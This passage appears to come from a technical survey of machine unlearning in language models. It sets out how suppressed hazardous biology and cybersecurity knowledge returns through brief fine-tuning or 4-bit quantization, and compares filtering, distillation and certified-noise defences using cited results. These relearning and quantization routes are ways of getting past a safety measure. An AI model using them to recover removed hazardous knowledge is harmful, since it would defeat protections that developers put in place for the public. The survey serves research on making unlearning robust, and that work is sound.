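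Attacks that search for a special prompt can also supply information. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so a prompt of that length could in principle contain the answers it seems to draw out of the model. This objection is weaker when the attacker adds very little information. In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues that Feng and colleagues cite, RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from outside the forget set raised it to 62.4%. Those five examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

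Newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines three techniques and compares the result with RMU on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts.

| Facts | Original model | RMU | RMU, after fine-tuning | Combination | Combination, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
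| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The combination also did little damage to the model's other knowledge. After the model unlearned the cybersecurity facts, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.1% to 64.7%.

Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which representations vary most, and that fine-tuning quickly reverses those changes. Their method shifts the changes into directions with little variation. In their simplified analysis, T steps of fine-tuning undo a share of about

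1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. A second argument in the paper suggests that an attacker may never rebuild these directions reliably. Both arguments concern recovery by fine-tuning, so they leave open how much an observer could learn from the weights in some other way.

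### Gradient steps as maps on the weights

Most unlearning methods change the weights by gradient steps. The earlier proof that training keeps prompts distinct relied on a property of each step,

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

namely that it is locally invertible for almost all weights. According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, this holds whichever batch of data the step uses. It also suggests, though the paper doesn't say so, that unlearning by gradient steps will not normally make two different training histories end in the same weights.

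To see why, fix the model's random initial weights, θ₀. Let A(θ₀) be the weights after training on data that say 1948, and B(θ₀) the weights after training on the same data with 1949 instead. Then apply the same unlearning steps, U, to both. The squared distance

‖U(A(θ₀)) − U(B(θ₀))‖²

is a real-analytic function of θ₀, so it is either zero for all initial weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Unless the two histories always end in the same place, they almost surely end in different places. Someone who knew θ₀ and the rest of the training data could run both histories and see which one produced the model.

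This argument is limited because an attacker usually doesn't know the initial weights θ₀. Uncertainty about θ₀ can mask the small difference that one fact makes, so the mutual information may be far below 1 bit even though no two histories collide.

A locally invertible map can also merge points that are far apart. With a single weight, the loss θ⁴/2 and a step size of ½, the map is θ − θ³. It is locally invertible everywhere except at two points, yet it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. Small steps avoid this. If the gradient changes by at most K times the distance between two weight vectors x and y, then

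‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≥ (1 − ηK)‖x − y‖

so a step size below 1/K merges nothing. Between 0 and 1 in the example, K is 6, and any step size below 1/6 keeps the points apart.

The unlearning procedure may also depend on the fact being removed. If a developer raises the loss on the sentence that contains the correct year, the two histories go through different maps. These maps could merge the two histories, just as an eraser that is given each author's gender can merge the two groups, but they could also leave a new clue. If the model gives 1948 an oddly low probability but treats 1947 and 1949 alike, someone could infer that the developer tried to suppress 1948.

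Finally, computers round the weights. Rounding is many-to-one, so one might expect it to help with forgetting, but it can do the opposite.

### Rounding that undoes unlearning

Developers often compress a finished model by quantizing its weights, rounding each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can bring back text that unlearning seemed to have removed.

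With N bits per weight, the levels are a distance

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

apart, where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in a block. If that is 200, the steps are 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values become 25, so the rounding erases the change. At 8 bits, they become 29.7 and 32.8. Such small changes are typical, because developers unlearn with low learning rates to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Rounding then merges the unlearned model with the original one, and the information it destroys is mostly about the unlearning.

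Zhang and colleagues tested models that had learned the Harry Potter novels. They gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book, from 0 to 100. To remove knowledge of the novels, they used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text, and NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains the model to give the text a lower probability than before. They combined each method with one of two ways to preserve the model's other abilities.

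| Model | Full precision | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping other outputs close to the original's | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, keeping other outputs close to the original's | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on other text | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO, with training on other text | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Quantization did not help the retrained model reproduce the novels, so the recovered text did not come from general knowledge. Rounding uses only the weights, so by the data-processing inequality it could not have added the text, and the unlearned weights must already have held it. Across both of the paper's datasets and the methods that preserve other abilities, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, compared with 83% at 4 bits. Quantizing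 to 8 bits changed little.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a rise from about 13% to 54% on news articles. They explain that unlearning works only within a narrow region of weights, and rounding can easily move the weights out of it. To prevent this, they simulate rounding of the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With one version of gradient ascent, this lowered a 4-bit model's score on questions about the forgotten articles from 50.1 to 28.3. But its score on articles it was meant to keep also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8, compared with 46.5 for the retrained 4-bit model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

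Whether quantization restores unlearned facts depends on the unlearning method and on how developers store the weights. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) unlearned facts by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. With one method, simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 0.8% to 15.1%, but the effect did not appear when they merged the adapter into the model before quantizing it. Their own method resisted the rounding but reduced accuracy on the facts to be kept to 4.5%, compared with 52.1% for plain gradient ascent. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that models unlearned with its method still reproduce little of the forgotten news and books at 4 bits. If unlearning survives quantization, the change to the weights was large enough or suitably placed, but the information may still be there.

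### Networks with readable weights

Nobody can yet look at a large model's weights and tell which ones store a fact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)", and its first-layer weights visibly encoded each clause. The researchers then made the networks forget one clause.

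They compared gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. A task vector is the change in weights from further training on a concept, and subtracting it should weaken the concept. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, here using only data without the target clause. The distance in the table is one minus the cosine between the clause's old and new weights, for the neurons that detect clauses. It is 0 if the weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. The last column shows how many networks recognised the clause again at least 80% of the time within 60 rounds of training on other clauses.

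| Method | Distance from the original weights | Recovered from unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% |

The first two methods stopped the network from recognising the clause but left its encoding almost untouched. Training on unrelated clauses then moved the weights back along nearly the same line as unlearning had. The unrelated data did not contain the missing clause, so the network must have kept it. The distilled networks had built new encodings for the other clauses. They could still learn the missing clause from examples of it alone, in a median of 17 rounds, but none learned it within 60 rounds when those examples were mixed with examples of the other clauses. These networks are tiny, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether large models behave the same way.

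### Leaving the data out

Retraining from scratch meets Deeb and Roger's criterion if neither the remaining data nor the choice of what to delete depends on the fact being removed, because the fact then cannot affect the weights. But the developer has to find every document that reveals the fact and pay for the whole training run again.

Filtering the data before the first training run avoids the need for a second one. In the experiment on hazardous biology mentioned earlier, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) trained each model on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords cleared more than 90% of documents for training, and a small classifier checked the rest. The classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer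 undo most protections that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt.

The amount of training a model needs to relearn a topic does not always reflect how much knowledge is left, as *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to a billion parameters, using medicine as the unwanted topic, and filtered out the fifth of the training text that was most medical. In one version, they also took a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows the results for the largest models.

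| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

Gradient ascent used medical documents that the filtered model never saw, so the resulting weights could depend on those documents in ways that the filtered model's could not. Yet the model that underwent gradient ascent needed 20 times as much text as the filtered model to relearn the topic. A model that is slower to relearn a topic may therefore still contain more information about it. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. These figures are not comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, because a model can get better at predicting medical text partly by picking up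 its vocabulary and style, without learning particular facts.

### Copying a model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared two ways to imitate a model that had never seen the unwanted data. In one experiment, where the unwanted ability was Korean, they trained a bilingual model to match the outputs of an English-only model almost perfectly, and trained a network with random weights to do the same. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly because matching outputs had left the knowledge in its weights, while the other network took about as long as the English-only model.

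A fresh network trained to imitate an unlearned model receives information about the old training data only through that model's outputs. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot contain more information about a forgotten fact than those outputs do. Some information can still get through, since a long list of exact probabilities can carry a lot of it. The unlearned model also has to suppress the unwanted ability well. In an arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less when the unlearned model still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems than when it solved 1.3%.

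Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did. It used 60–80% of the computation and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

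Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work. With β = 0, the damage multiplies every weight by 1 − α, which is invertible and removes no information by itself. Any removal would have to happen during the repair, which again uses gradient steps. The results show that the model relearns slowly, but they don't show that its weights have lost all trace of the data.

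### Noise with a certificate

Certified unlearning adds enough random noise to guarantee a limit on what remains. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with a reference procedure that uses only the retained data. An unlearning procedure is (ε,δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible weights,

P(unlearned weights in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference weights in S) + δ

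and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that the founding year appears only in the deleted data. The 1948 and 1949 histories then have the same reference distribution. With δ = 0, the probabilities of any result under the two histories differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), so an observer who guesses the year from the weights is right at most

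e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

of the time. That is 55% for ε = 0.1 but 88% for ε = 1. Unlike a recovery test, this limit covers every possible attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The usual procedure fine-tunes the model on retained data, limits the size of each gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) calculates how much noise is enough without assuming that the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. The noise has to hide the largest difference the deleted data could have made, and that much noise can ruin the model's accuracy.

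Some recent work reduces the noise. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that unlearning can need less noise than differential privacy, a standard guarantee that protects every person in a dataset, because unlearning does not have to hide the retained data. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example being deleted. When the original training is noisy, however, the paper's full certificate covers only ridge regression, a form of linear regression, and the paper identifies the nonlinear training of deep networks as the main obstacle to extending it. Its image experiments freeze a network's features and train only a final linear layer. The certificate then covers only that layer, so it protects a deleted image only if the frozen features were not learned from it.
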